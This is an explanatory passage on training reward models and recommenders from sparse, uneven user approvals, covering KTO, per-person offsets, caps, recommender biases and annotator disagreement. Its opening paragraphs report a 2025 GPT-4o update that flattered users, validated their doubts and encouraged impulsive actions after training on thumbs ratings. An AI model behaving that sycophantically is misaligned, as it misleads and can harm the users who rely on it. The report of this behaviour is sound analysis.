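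A 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-based reward.

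Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A user who found the flattery irritating but never pressed a button would not have affected the thumbs data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and added that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

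### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Williams and colleagues trained their chatbot with repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method designed for responses labelled individually as good or bad. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues named the method after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

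KTO trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. For each answer it calculates

r = log (probability of the answer now / probability of the answer before training)

so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. The loss depends on the label:

good answer: loss = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

bad answer: loss = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

The reference point, z, measures how far the model as a whole has drifted from its starting point. To reduce the loss on a good answer, training has to raise r by more than that drift. The constant β sets how quickly the loss levels off, and the class weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) labels count.

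KTO matched or beat DPO, which needs comparisons, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Its class weights also let it handle very unequal numbers of good and bad labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend making the total weight of the good labels 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, so if bad labels are ten times as common, each good label should get 10 to 15 times the weight of each bad one. With suitable weights, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

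*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) uses these weights for language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right, and *SLIME* (2026) describes them as a way to handle extreme imbalance between labels.

They correct for a shortage of good labels, but not for who supplied them. If a developer counts the 994,100 unmarked messages in the example as bad, the recommended weight on each heart is between 168 and 253. Every heart gets the same weight, so the generous people still supply 85% of the total weight on hearts.

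A developer who knew who gave each heart could apply the rule within each person's record. A selective person's single heart would get a weight of 999, to balance their 999 unmarked messages, and each of a generous person's 50 hearts would get a weight of 19. Everyone would then have roughly equal influence, but the result would depend heavily on single hearts, some of which would be accidental. By a standard formula, the 5,900 weighted hearts would give estimates about as precise as 1,100 hearts of equal weight.

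KTO could also work against people with unusual taste because its loss is almost flat for answers that the model has made much less likely, so a heart on such an answer has little effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, but they warn that the method may also ignore examples that are hard to learn but necessary. A selective person's heart for an unusual answer can look just like a wrong label.

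"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also proves that, when people disagree about two answers to the same prompt and λ_D equals λ_U, KTO's update favours the answer that wins more of the comparisons. DPO can end up favouring the other answer if the starting model gives it a much higher probability. Favouring the answer with more wins is reasonable if every person contributes equally, but in a log of hearts, a small minority of people can supply most of the labels.

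### An intercept for each person

Wang and colleagues correct for the chance that someone reacts. Their method, ImplicitRM, trains one estimator of whether a user is satisfied and another of whether a satisfied user would react. It weights the possible explanations for each unmarked message by how likely they are. On one dataset with simulated feedback, it explained 52% of the variation in users' true satisfaction, compared with 15% for a model that treated every unmarked message as a dislike. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimated probabilities are correct.

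ImplicitRM estimates the chance of a reaction from the prompt and the answer alone. It can learn that people seldom copy a casual reply, but not that Ana seldom clicks on anything. The simplest way to add that information is an *intercept* for each person, b:

log [P(heart) / P(no heart)] = r(message) + b

This is the Rasch model again, except that a reward model supplies the message's quality, r, and b is the person's leniency. For a message with r = 0, a selective person in the example would have b = −6.9 and a generous person b = −2.9. Training estimates r and b together, and the developer then discards b and uses r to train the chatbot. Because b accounts for some people giving more hearts, the reward model's fit no longer improves when it recognises those people. It also no longer gives scores that are too low to the kinds of message that selective people happen to receive.

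The intercept barely changes whose taste the model learns. Each response provides information about r in proportion to p(1 − p). The 900,000 responses from selective people provide 900,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 899 units, and the 100,000 from generous people provide 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 4,750. So the generous people still account for 84% of the information. If they prefer warm messages to terse ones by 1 on the scale of r, and the selective people prefer terse ones by 1, the fitted r is about 0.7 higher for warm messages.

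Some people also gave no hearts, so their best-fitting intercept is minus infinity. Shrinkage can replace it with a sensible number, but no adjustment can recover their taste from a record without hearts.

### A cap on each person's hearts

A developer can change how much influence each person has by limiting how many of that person's hearts count. The table assumes that every selective person has given exactly one heart.

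| Most hearts counted per person | Hearts left | Share from the generous people |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 5,900 | 85% |
| 10 | 1,900 | 53% |
| 5 | 1,400 | 36% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% |

A cap of one gives every person equal influence but discards 83% of the hearts. A developer could instead keep them all and weight each of a generous person's 50 hearts at 1/50, which is the equal budget described earlier. Either way, the developer should treat the person's unmarked messages the same way. Otherwise, someone left with 1 heart and 950 unmarked messages would seem to dislike nearly everything, including messages much like the ones they loved.

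Peng and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for caps. They built pairs of equal-sized training sets from WildChat, with one set in each pair drawing on ten times as many users as the other. At each size, the reward model trained on more users did better on a standard benchmark. A cap would similarly spread a fixed number of labels over more people. However, the benchmark tests whether a reward model picks the generally better answer, so it can't show whether selective people get more of what they love.

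The level of the cap matters too. *CharacterFlywheel* caps each chatbot character at 3% of the conversations in its data. A 3% cap on each person's share of the hearts would have no effect here, because each generous person gives only 0.8% of them.

### Comparing a person's hearts with their own unmarked messages

A *within-person contrast* compares a message that someone approved with one that the same person saw and didn't approve:

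loss = −log σ(r(approved) − r(not approved))

The person's intercept would appear in both scores, so it cancels and nobody has to estimate it. This turns hearts into the kind of comparison developers already use to train reward models.

It also works fairly well when a person leaves loved items unmarked, provided they love few things. In the earlier example with a response propensity of 5%, the person loved only about 9.5% of the unmarked items, so roughly nine in ten contrasts would compare a loved item with one they didn't love.

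Contrasts alone still give generous people more influence. A selective person with 1 heart and 999 unmarked messages provides 999 pairs, while a generous person with 50 hearts and 950 unmarked messages provides 47,500. The generous people again supply 84% of the pairs, so a developer who wants each person to count equally still has to weight or cap them.

The choice of pairs matters as well. If Ana hearts a poem and leaves an answer about tax unmarked, the contrast may show only that she enjoys poetry more than tax. Pairs from similar requests are more useful, and two answers to the same request are best. To test how much is lost without such pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of comparisons and kept one answer from each. A reward model trained on the separate answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But the dataset had equal numbers of good and bad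 answers, unlike a log in which some people approve fifty times as often as others.

Timing can also distort a contrast. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) asked workers to rate single answers from 1 to 5. A model that used the text and the workers' mouse and eye movements explained only about 5% of the variation in the ratings, partly because workers had different habits and rarely changed their score within a session. The researchers then asked the workers to compare each answer with the previous one, and 70% of the judgments favoured the current answer. If the later answers weren't really better, a model trained on these comparisons would learn to score answers higher for coming later.

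Hearts at the end of a conversation would cause a similar error, because comparing hearted farewells with earlier messages would train the model to rate farewells highly. Comparing closing messages only with other closing messages would avoid this.

If all 1,000 people in the example count equally, terse messages score higher and the 100 generous people get a style they don't enjoy. With a single score for each message, one group will be disappointed unless it's clear from the conversation who is asking.

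## How recommender systems treat people who seldom approve

Recommender systems record who gave each heart or star, but they can still serve selective people badly because such people give few strong approvals to learn from.

### Separating strictness from taste

The short lists of hidden traits, or features, mentioned earlier come from a method called *matrix factorisation*. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the version they used in their winning entries for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings:

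predicted rating = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is the person's offset and b_i is the item's offset. The last term measures how well the person and the item match. It multiplies each of the item's features (q_i) by the person's interest in that feature (p_u) and adds up the results.

Koren and colleagues give the example of Joe, "a critical user" who rates films 0.3 stars below average. The average rating is 3.7, and *Titanic* gets 0.5 stars more than the average film. Before adjusting for Joe's taste, the system predicts that he will give *Titanic* 3.7 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 3.9 stars.

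Like mean-centring, Joe's offset accounts for his strictness but can't change which film ranks first for him. That ranking depends only on each film's own offset and how well the film matches his tastes.

The match can recover a preference that a pooled model loses. In the example of Ana and the nine generous raters, the offsets alone predict that Ana will give P 3.6 and R 3.0, but she gave them 2 and 5. With one feature added, the model fits all 40 ratings exactly. Even if the system learned that feature at a fifth of its full strength, it would recommend R to Ana and P to the others.

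### Why sparse feedback leads to popular items

With dozens of features per person, the system could easily mistake a few accidental ratings for a taste. To prevent this, it minimises

squared prediction errors + λ × (squares of the learned numbers)

This is called *regularisation*. The penalty is a form of shrinkage because it keeps the learned numbers near zero unless the ratings provide good evidence for moving them. If a person's features shrink to zero, the match disappears and only the items' offsets determine the ranking. Those offsets come from everyone's ratings, so the person gets the same ranking as everyone else.

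Suppose a popular film has an offset of 0.8 and an obscure silent film has an offset of 0. A particular person's love of silent films adds 1.2 to their rating of the silent film and nothing to their rating of the popular one, so the silent film should rank first. If the system has ratings from this person for n silent films, and applies the penalty once per person, it estimates the match as

1.2 × n / (n + λ)

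With λ at 10, five ratings give an estimate of 0.4, so the system recommends the popular film. The two films tie at 20 ratings, and the silent film ranks first only after that. One training method that Koren and colleagues describe applies the penalty at every rating instead, so the result depends on the share of the person's ratings that are for silent films.

Whether the model keeps the feature also depends on how many people share Ana's tastes. In her example, if the penalty applies only to the features, the feature that sets her apart disappears once λ reaches about 2.8. With two people like Ana among 20, it would not disappear until λ reached about 4.0.

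Real recommenders favour popular items. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2021), in *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems*, studied MovieLens 1M, a public set of film ratings. In it, 111 films, less than 3% of the total, received just over 20% of the ratings. Matrix factorisation with offsets drew more than 74% of its recommendations from those films. Even the third of users who had rated the smallest share of popular films were recommended too many of them. The offsets probably aren't the only cause, since a recommender that looked for similar items drew all its recommendations from the same 111 films.

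Koren and colleagues suggest helping people who rate few items by adding features based on what they watched, bought or browsed. This gives the system more data to learn from, but the fact that someone chose a film doesn't show that they loved it.

### Mainstream bias

Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, define *mainstream bias* as a recommender's tendency to give better recommendations to people with mainstream taste. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, measured it on three datasets. They ordered users by how similar their records were to everyone else's, then divided them into five equal groups. The table shows ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the least and most typical groups under a standard recommender and one that adapts to different kinds of user.

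| Dataset | Standard, least typical | Standard, most typical | Adapted, least typical | Adapted, most typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.235 | 0.455 | 0.275 | 0.473 |
| Yelp | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.077 | 0.151 |
| Amazon CDs and vinyl | 0.110 | 0.160 | 0.139 | 0.201 |

The adapted recommender combines 100 smaller models. For each user, it gives more weight to the models that best predict data held back from that user's record. It also changes how much weight each user gets during training, because unusual tastes take longer to learn. In one test, accuracy peaked after about 60 passes through the data for the most typical users and almost 300 for the least typical. A developer who stopped training when average accuracy was highest could stop too early for the least typical users.

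The least typical users gained 17% on MovieLens, 13% on Yelp and 27% on Amazon. The most typical users gained too, and the gap between the groups narrowed by 9% on MovieLens but widened by 10% on Yelp and 25% on Amazon. On all three datasets, the method met Pan and colleagues' goal of helping the worst-served users without harming the others.

### Niche taste, low activity and low approval

These figures don't show how well recommenders serve selective raters. Pan and colleagues measured the similarity of two users by dividing the number of items both had rated by the number that either had rated. If one person has rated 20 films and another has rated 200, their similarity can't exceed 0.1, even if the second person has rated all 20 of the first person's films. People who rate little can therefore appear to have unusual taste.

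The method also counted every rating as positive, however low. The table shows how it would probably classify three invented people.

| Ratings | What is unusual | Probable group |
|---|---|---|
| 300 obscure films, with 5 stars for half | Niche taste | Least typical |
| 20 popular films, with 5 stars for half | Low activity | Least typical |
| 300 popular films, with 5 stars for three | Low approval rate | Most typical |

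The test would count a recommended film as a success even if the selective person later gave it 2 stars. The earlier MovieLens comparison by Sun and colleagues is more relevant because it grouped people by how high they rated and found that those who rated low got worse recommendations.

Tests of how accurately a system predicts star ratings can miss its failures with selective people for another reason. If someone gives 3 stars to 98 films and 5 stars to two, a system that always predicts 3 has a typical error of only 0.28 stars. This person appears easy to serve, although the system has missed both films they love.

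### Giving badly served people more weight

*Cost-sensitive* training makes errors on some users count more than errors on others. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, first trained an ordinary recommender and measured how well it served each user on held-out data. Li then trained it again, giving the worst-served users up to 80 times as much weight as the best-served.

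The table shows how ranking quality changed with the largest weights. The first two results columns group users by how well the ordinary recommender served them, and the last column groups them by similarity to other users.

| Dataset | Worst-served fifth | Best-served fifth | Least typical fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | +3.89% | −1.05% | +3.12% |
| BeerAdvocate | +2.98% | −2.54% | −2.92% |
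| Amazon digital music | +5.45% | −5.15% | +0.23% |
| Amazon musical instruments | +4.48% | −2.86% | +0.16% |

Some of the gains for the worst-served users may not be real, because Li selected those users with the same test data that later measured their improvement. Some had probably just been unlucky in the first test and would have had better results with any retrained model. Grouping users by similarity instead avoids this problem, and most of the gain then disappears. Another explanation, which Li offers, is that similarity is a poor guide to who needs help. Four published measures of mainstream taste disagreed so much that the same user could be typical on one and unusual on another.

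Li also had to leave out people with fewer than 15 ratings, because measuring how well the system serves someone requires enough data about them. Each user's ratings had to include at least five each for training, validation and testing. Someone with only two strong approvals could qualify by having enough other ratings, but the method counted every rating as positive, so it treated those two approvals like the rest.

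*Leave No User Behind* tries to stop recommenders from making unusual users look like everyone else by training them to preserve enough information about each user to reconstruct the text of that user's reviews. On two Amazon datasets and BeerAdvocate, the typical error fell by 0.006 to 0.027 stars for the middle 80% of users but rose by 0.012 to 0.031 stars for the 10% whose ratings were hardest to predict. The paper describes this as "collateral damage on a minority of users who are hard to satisfy anyway". Some of those users may have been selective, but the study didn't measure approval rates.

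### Using a rare response to interpret common ones

People click, reply and watch far more often than they press a heart, but these more common actions are ambiguous. Someone may reply to a post because it made them angry. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) uses one explicit response, called an *anchor*, to work out what the other actions mean. The designer assumes that people who give a positive anchor almost always value the item, or that people who give a negative one almost never do.

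A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose people value 40% of the videos they see and heart only videos they value. They finish 50% of all videos but 80% of the ones they heart. If hearting depends only on whether they value the video, they must also finish 80% of the valued videos they don't heart. Bayes' rule then gives

P(valued given finished) = 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.64

When someone finishes a video, the chance that they valued it rises from 40% to 64%. The system can apply this to every video that someone finishes, including those they didn't heart, so a few hearts could help it interpret thousands of viewings without one.

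The full method makes three assumptions about the anchor:

- It carries information about value whatever else the person did.
- It doesn't influence the person's other actions, because it is usually the last thing they do with an item.
- Once someone has pressed it, the actions that led them to press it reveal nothing more about whether they valued the item.

Milli and colleagues fitted one such model to three days of data on Twitter notifications, covering millions of users. Their anchor was the "See less often" button. They assumed that users valued half of all notifications, and the model estimated that users valued 65% of the notifications they clicked on, 77% of those whose video they watched and 93% of those they replied to.

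The results depended heavily on getting the links between actions right. Users often clicked on a notification before deciding they wanted to see fewer like it. When the model left out that link, it estimated that a click *lowered* the chance that the user valued the notification, to 32%. Milli and colleagues judged the final model by whether its estimates made sense, and didn't compare them with users' own reports of what they valued. They also warned against using Twitter's "favourite" button as a positive anchor, because people also pressed it to bookmark tweets or end conversations.

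The method can go badly wrong if only some people use the anchor. Suppose that only a fifth of users ever press hearts, and that they behave as in the example above. The other users also value 40% of videos, but they leave videos playing in the background, so they finish 30% of them whether they value them or not. Users now finish 34% of all videos, while the figure for hearted videos is still 80%. The calculation becomes

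0.8 × 0.4 / 0.34 = 0.94

The system estimates that people value 94% of the videos they finish. The true figure is 64% for people who press hearts and 40% for everyone else, for whom finishing a video is unrelated to valuing it. The error arises because the model omits the kind of person, which affects both hearting and finishing. For someone who never presses the heart, the anchor also provides no information about value, so the first assumption fails. Fitting a separate model to each person would help only those who sometimes press the heart.

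### Netflix's stars and thumbs

A service can also try to get more explicit feedback by changing its buttons. In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star scale with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* explains that many members were confused about what the stars did. On shopping and review sites, a person's stars contribute to a public average, but Netflix used them to personalise recommendations. Ratings activity tripled when Netflix tested thumbs.

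However, thumbs don't separate titles a person loves from titles they only like. Someone who would have given 5 stars to two titles in 100 and 4 stars to another 28 may give all 30 a thumbs-up, so the two they love look the same as the other 28. Although the system receives more ratings, it has less information about what this person loves most.

Netflix added a double thumbs-up button in 2022. Sims reports in *Super Like* that the company had tested it for almost a year after subscribers complained that the existing buttons were too binary. According to Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*, a single thumbs-up leads to similar recommendations, while a double one makes them more specific. A double thumbs-up for *Bridgerton*, for example, might lead to more shows with its cast or from its production company.

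Netflix's new button lets a selective person mark the two titles they love, but Netflix doesn't say in its announcement whether it adjusts for how often each person uses the button.

### Asking people whether they are satisfied

Some platforms ask people directly whether they liked something. Kuaishou shows some viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" under a video once they have watched seven seconds or half of it. They can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain". *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the question accompanies about 0.5% of video views and that viewers respond less than 2% of the time, which comes to fewer than one answer per 10,000 views.

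In ordinary training, clicks and watch time would overwhelm so few answers, so the researchers gave the answers their own small set of weights. The main model can use the output of these weights, but training on clicks can't change the weights themselves. A further training step, adapted from direct preference optimisation, moves the main model's rankings towards videos that viewers found satisfying.

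In a week-long test in two parts of the app, the rate of "Satisfied" answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, and the rate of "Dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% and 1.13%. Watch time also rose by about half a percent.

This method keeps clicks from outweighing the rarer answers, but people who answer often can still outweigh those who seldom do. Someone who watches 200 videos a day would, on average, answer less than once in 50 days. The system therefore has to predict what satisfies them largely from other people's answers. The study doesn't report whether the improvement reached people who are hard to please. A platform could give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond, as TikTok's researchers did with their satisfaction surveys, but it would still have very few answers from any one person.

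### When the system stops showing what someone loves

A recommender also affects the data it later learns from, because people can't approve what they never see. If it shows a selective person mostly popular items, it collects little evidence that they would prefer something else. Li argues, citing earlier research, that this sort of feedback loop makes recommendations better for mainstream users and worse for others over time.

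Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated such loops over two years, starting from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. They tested eight recommenders and retrained them every month on the simulated users' choices. They varied how often users followed the recommendations, from never to always.

Each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender. This happened even when users never followed the recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. The simulation drew many of the users' independent choices from popular items and items they had chosen before, which probably narrowed their consumption by itself. But users who followed recommendations more often generally ended up with more varied consumption, especially on Last.fm.

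Across all users, however, recommendations often concentrated demand on the same items. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item sells equally well and approaches 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when users ignored the recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. Another recommender, which suggested items similar to a user's past choices, directed some demand to less popular items. The effects on Last.fm were much smaller. The study used purchases and listening instead of approvals and didn't examine selective people separately.

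Selective people may be at particular risk because a system can drop a genre before they find anything in it to approve. Suppose someone loves 5% of silent films and 0.5% of everything else, and always approves what they love. If the system stops showing a genre after ten films without an approval, it has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of dropping the genre they love most. For someone who loves half of all silent films, the chance is 0.1%. The system would need to show the selective person 59 silent films to have a 95% chance of getting even one approval, and they wouldn't love most of those films.

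## Telling a distinctive preference from noise when raters disagree

When a selective person approves something, the approval may reflect a real preference, a mistake or a passing mood. The usual safeguard is to ask several people about each item. This exposes mistakes, but it can also make a real preference look like a mistake.

### Majority votes and soft labels

*Annotators* are people who label data for training AI, for example by marking comments as hateful or harmless. Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the most common one. If three annotators each have a 90% chance of giving the right label, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time.

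The same arithmetic puts unusual taste at a disadvantage. If one person in ten shares Ana's taste and three randomly chosen people judge each item, people like Ana are in the majority only 2.8% of the time.

Majority labels can also contradict one another even if every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, imagine two groups of annotators, each labeling a different post that contains the same phrase. Most of one group finds the phrase offensive and most of the other doesn't, so only one post is labeled hate speech.

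Dawid and Skene's method and many later ones account for each annotator's reliability, but they still look for one correct label. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe early attempts to use the disagreement itself, such as a 2012 method that penalised a model more for errors on items the annotators had agreed on unanimously.

A *soft label* records the share of people who chose each option instead of only the winner. If nine people in ten prefer P to R, the soft label for P is 0.9. Training then minimises

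loss = −[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

where s is the share of people who chose P and q is the model's prediction. The loss is lowest when q equals s.

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models that judge other models' answers. They trained one version on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each. They trained another on 50,000 comparisons with one vote each, using a reward of 1 − (q − y)², where y is 1 or 0 depending on the vote and q is the predicted probability that y is 1. If raters split 90% to 10%, predicting 90% earns 0.91 on average and predicting 100% earns 0.90, so a model can learn the split even from single votes.

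For Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, training on single votes reduced the squared error in the predicted share from 0.116 to 0.076, while training on ten votes per comparison reduced it to 0.097. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence, a much simpler fix, reduced the error to 0.084, which was better than the ten-vote result. The votes came from another language model playing different personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method captures disagreement between real people.

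Soft labels, like pooled comparisons, show how many raters disagree but not which ones, so they can't be used to tell a minority preference from random mistakes.

### A separate output for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept track of who gave each label. They started with BERT, a language model that turns text into a list of numbers, and added a separate final layer for each annotator. Each label trained its annotator's layer and the shared part of the model. To classify a new post, the model predicted every annotator's label and took the majority.

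The test used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators had labelled them for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table shows how well each method recovered the majority label. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most of the hateful posts without many false alarms.

| Method | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
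| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with a separate final layer for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Separate models did worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts to train a model for each of them. The spread of the shared model's predicted labels also indicated real disagreement better than the usual measures of model confidence.

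Some of the closest evidence on selective raters comes from a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled Reddit comments for emotions. On average, they marked only 1.6% of comments as showing fear and 4.0% as showing joy, and some gave no positive labels for an emotion. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues conclude that this scarcity made some annotators' labels hard or even impossible to learn. The method did worse than majority labels on four of the six emotions. After the researchers removed the 29 people with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, although most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

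Fear may be rare in Reddit comments, so these annotators weren't necessarily selective. But learning from someone who gives eight hearts in 500 messages poses the same difficulty. Keeping that person's labels separate prevents the majority from outvoting them, but leaves very little data to learn from.

### Juries of modelled annotators

*Jury Learning* (2022) lets a developer choose whose judgments count. It trains a model to predict how each annotator would rate a comment, based on the text, the annotator's identity and traits such as age, gender and politics. The developer then describes a jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of those averages.

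In the data, 17,280 people rated comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). On new comments, a pooled model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Adding people's traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding their identities as well reduced it to 0.61. If raters disagreed only because of random slips, knowing who was rating would not have helped. But some of the gain probably comes from differences in how harshly people rate overall, since earlier research on the same data found that a simple offset for each person greatly improved predictions.

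When 18 online moderators chose their own juries, the verdicts changed the classification of 14% of comments. If a jury's scores are averaged, the other jurors can still outvote a selective person, as other raters can in a plain average.

*Jury Learning* also warns that a model may treat similar people as interchangeable and erase what is unique about them, especially when they have given few ratings.

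### Grouping people or their reasons

More recent methods cluster annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) models each cluster, which gave better results than either majority labels or models of individual annotators. Clustering should help a selective person if others share their taste, but someone with more unusual taste may end up in a cluster that fits them badly.

In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group judgments instead of people. One version of their method clusters the reasons that annotators wrote for their labels, so the same person's judgments can belong to different groups. Training also encourages calibrated predictions for every group, so that something given a 70% chance happens about 70% of the time. The method outperformed earlier ones on several datasets. Written reasons could also help identify sincere approvals, but people rarely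 explain why they press the heart button.

Chua, Lee and colleagues argue in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) that choosing one winning answer discards others that people also accept. For example, "Malaysia's independence" can mean Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of Malaysia in 1963. Twenty Malaysians judged whether chatbot answers were acceptable, with three people judging three answers to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

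However, participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same test, so the 79% figure can't distinguish real agreement from noise. The written reasons are better evidence, because participants often gave coherent local, practical or cultural grounds for accepting an answer that didn't win.

### Reward models and answers that divide people

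With only three raters per item, it is hard to tell a divisive answer from one that a single person misjudged. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for each of 750 chatbot answers to open-ended requests. They also had 25 people judge each of 500 pairs of answers.

They compared these judgments with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four language models acting as judges. All three kinds of score matched average human ratings less well both on the answers that divided people most and on answers that people considered similarly good.

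Part of the decline may be statistical. The main measure of disagreement is highest when ratings are spread evenly over the five points, which makes the average 3. The most divisive answers therefore tend to have similar averages, which leaves little difference for a reward model to predict. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern with other ways of choosing divisive answers, but those results don't entirely rule out this explanation.

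Matching the average perfectly still wouldn't do much for a selective person, whose lone 5 barely changes the average of 25 ratings.

Finer rating scales let a system make more use of differences between raters. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) had 39 Thai crowdworkers answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They trained a neural network to take some workers' answers and predict the distribution of the others' answers. They compared it with a simpler method, which used the distribution of the first group's own answers, pulled towards the overall average.

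The network matched the simpler method with 54% fewer people on the 11-point scale and 44% fewer on a five-point scale, but needed almost as many on a two-point scale. Kagrecha and colleagues explain this using the example of a harsh rater. How negative that person's score is helps predict how positive other people's scores will be, but a two-point scale hides the difference between mildly and strongly negative scores.

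A rating of 4 from a selective person could therefore be informative in a way that a missing heart isn't. But the network uses that person's ratings to predict what other people think, not what that person will love.

### Asking again and changing the wording

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings aren't preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Such answers are called *non-attitudes*. People also form *constructed preferences* on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. Other odd ratings come from raters misreading the task.

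One test is to have the same person rate the same answer again. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a participant's ratings of an identical answer to an identical prompt differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

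The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a real but unsettled preference. But they had selected only inconsistent cases, so the 57% doesn't apply to ratings in general. They also classified cases partly by content, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting.

Another test is to reword a request and see whether a person's rating changes. PluriHarms is a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.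 The average ratings for that pair also differed by 15 points, so some people may have seen a real difference.

Rewording an answer is less useful for testing taste, because the wording may be what someone likes. Ana may love a terse answer and dislike a friendly one with the same content. A researcher should therefore reword the question they ask her, not the answer she is rating.

### Consistency across related items

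A third test compares a person's ratings of related items. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

If the ratio is well below 1, the person gives similar ratings to requests in that theme. If it is near 1, their ratings vary as much within the theme as among randomly chosen requests.

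Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The averages formed a continuum, with no separate group of bad annotators. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences. Of the remaining variation in the ratio, about 51% was between themes and only 11% was between people, so removing a few people would not solve the problem.

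Filtering out less consistent annotators could also change the majority's verdict. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. In simulations with five annotators per request, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, while using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

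The ratio can be badly misleading for a selective person. Suppose Ana gives a 5 to five of 100 answers and a 2 to the rest. Ten of the answers are poems, including all five she rated 5. Her ratings of poems have 5.8 times the variance expected in a random ten of her ratings, so the test would label her highly inconsistent, though she may just have firm opinions about poetry.

### Filters that remove unusual raters

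Some studies remove raters who disagree too much with the group. In *QoNext*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 people to rate chatbot answers that varied in accuracy, concision and speed. They standardised each person's ratings, then excluded raters with standardised scores above 2 or below -2 and raters whose rank correlation with the group's average was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Together, the rules removed 594 of 15,768 ratings, equivalent to 11 of the 292 rating sessions.

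Ana would fail this test. In the example with four answers, her rank correlation with the ten-person average is 0.26, while each generous rater's is 0.95.

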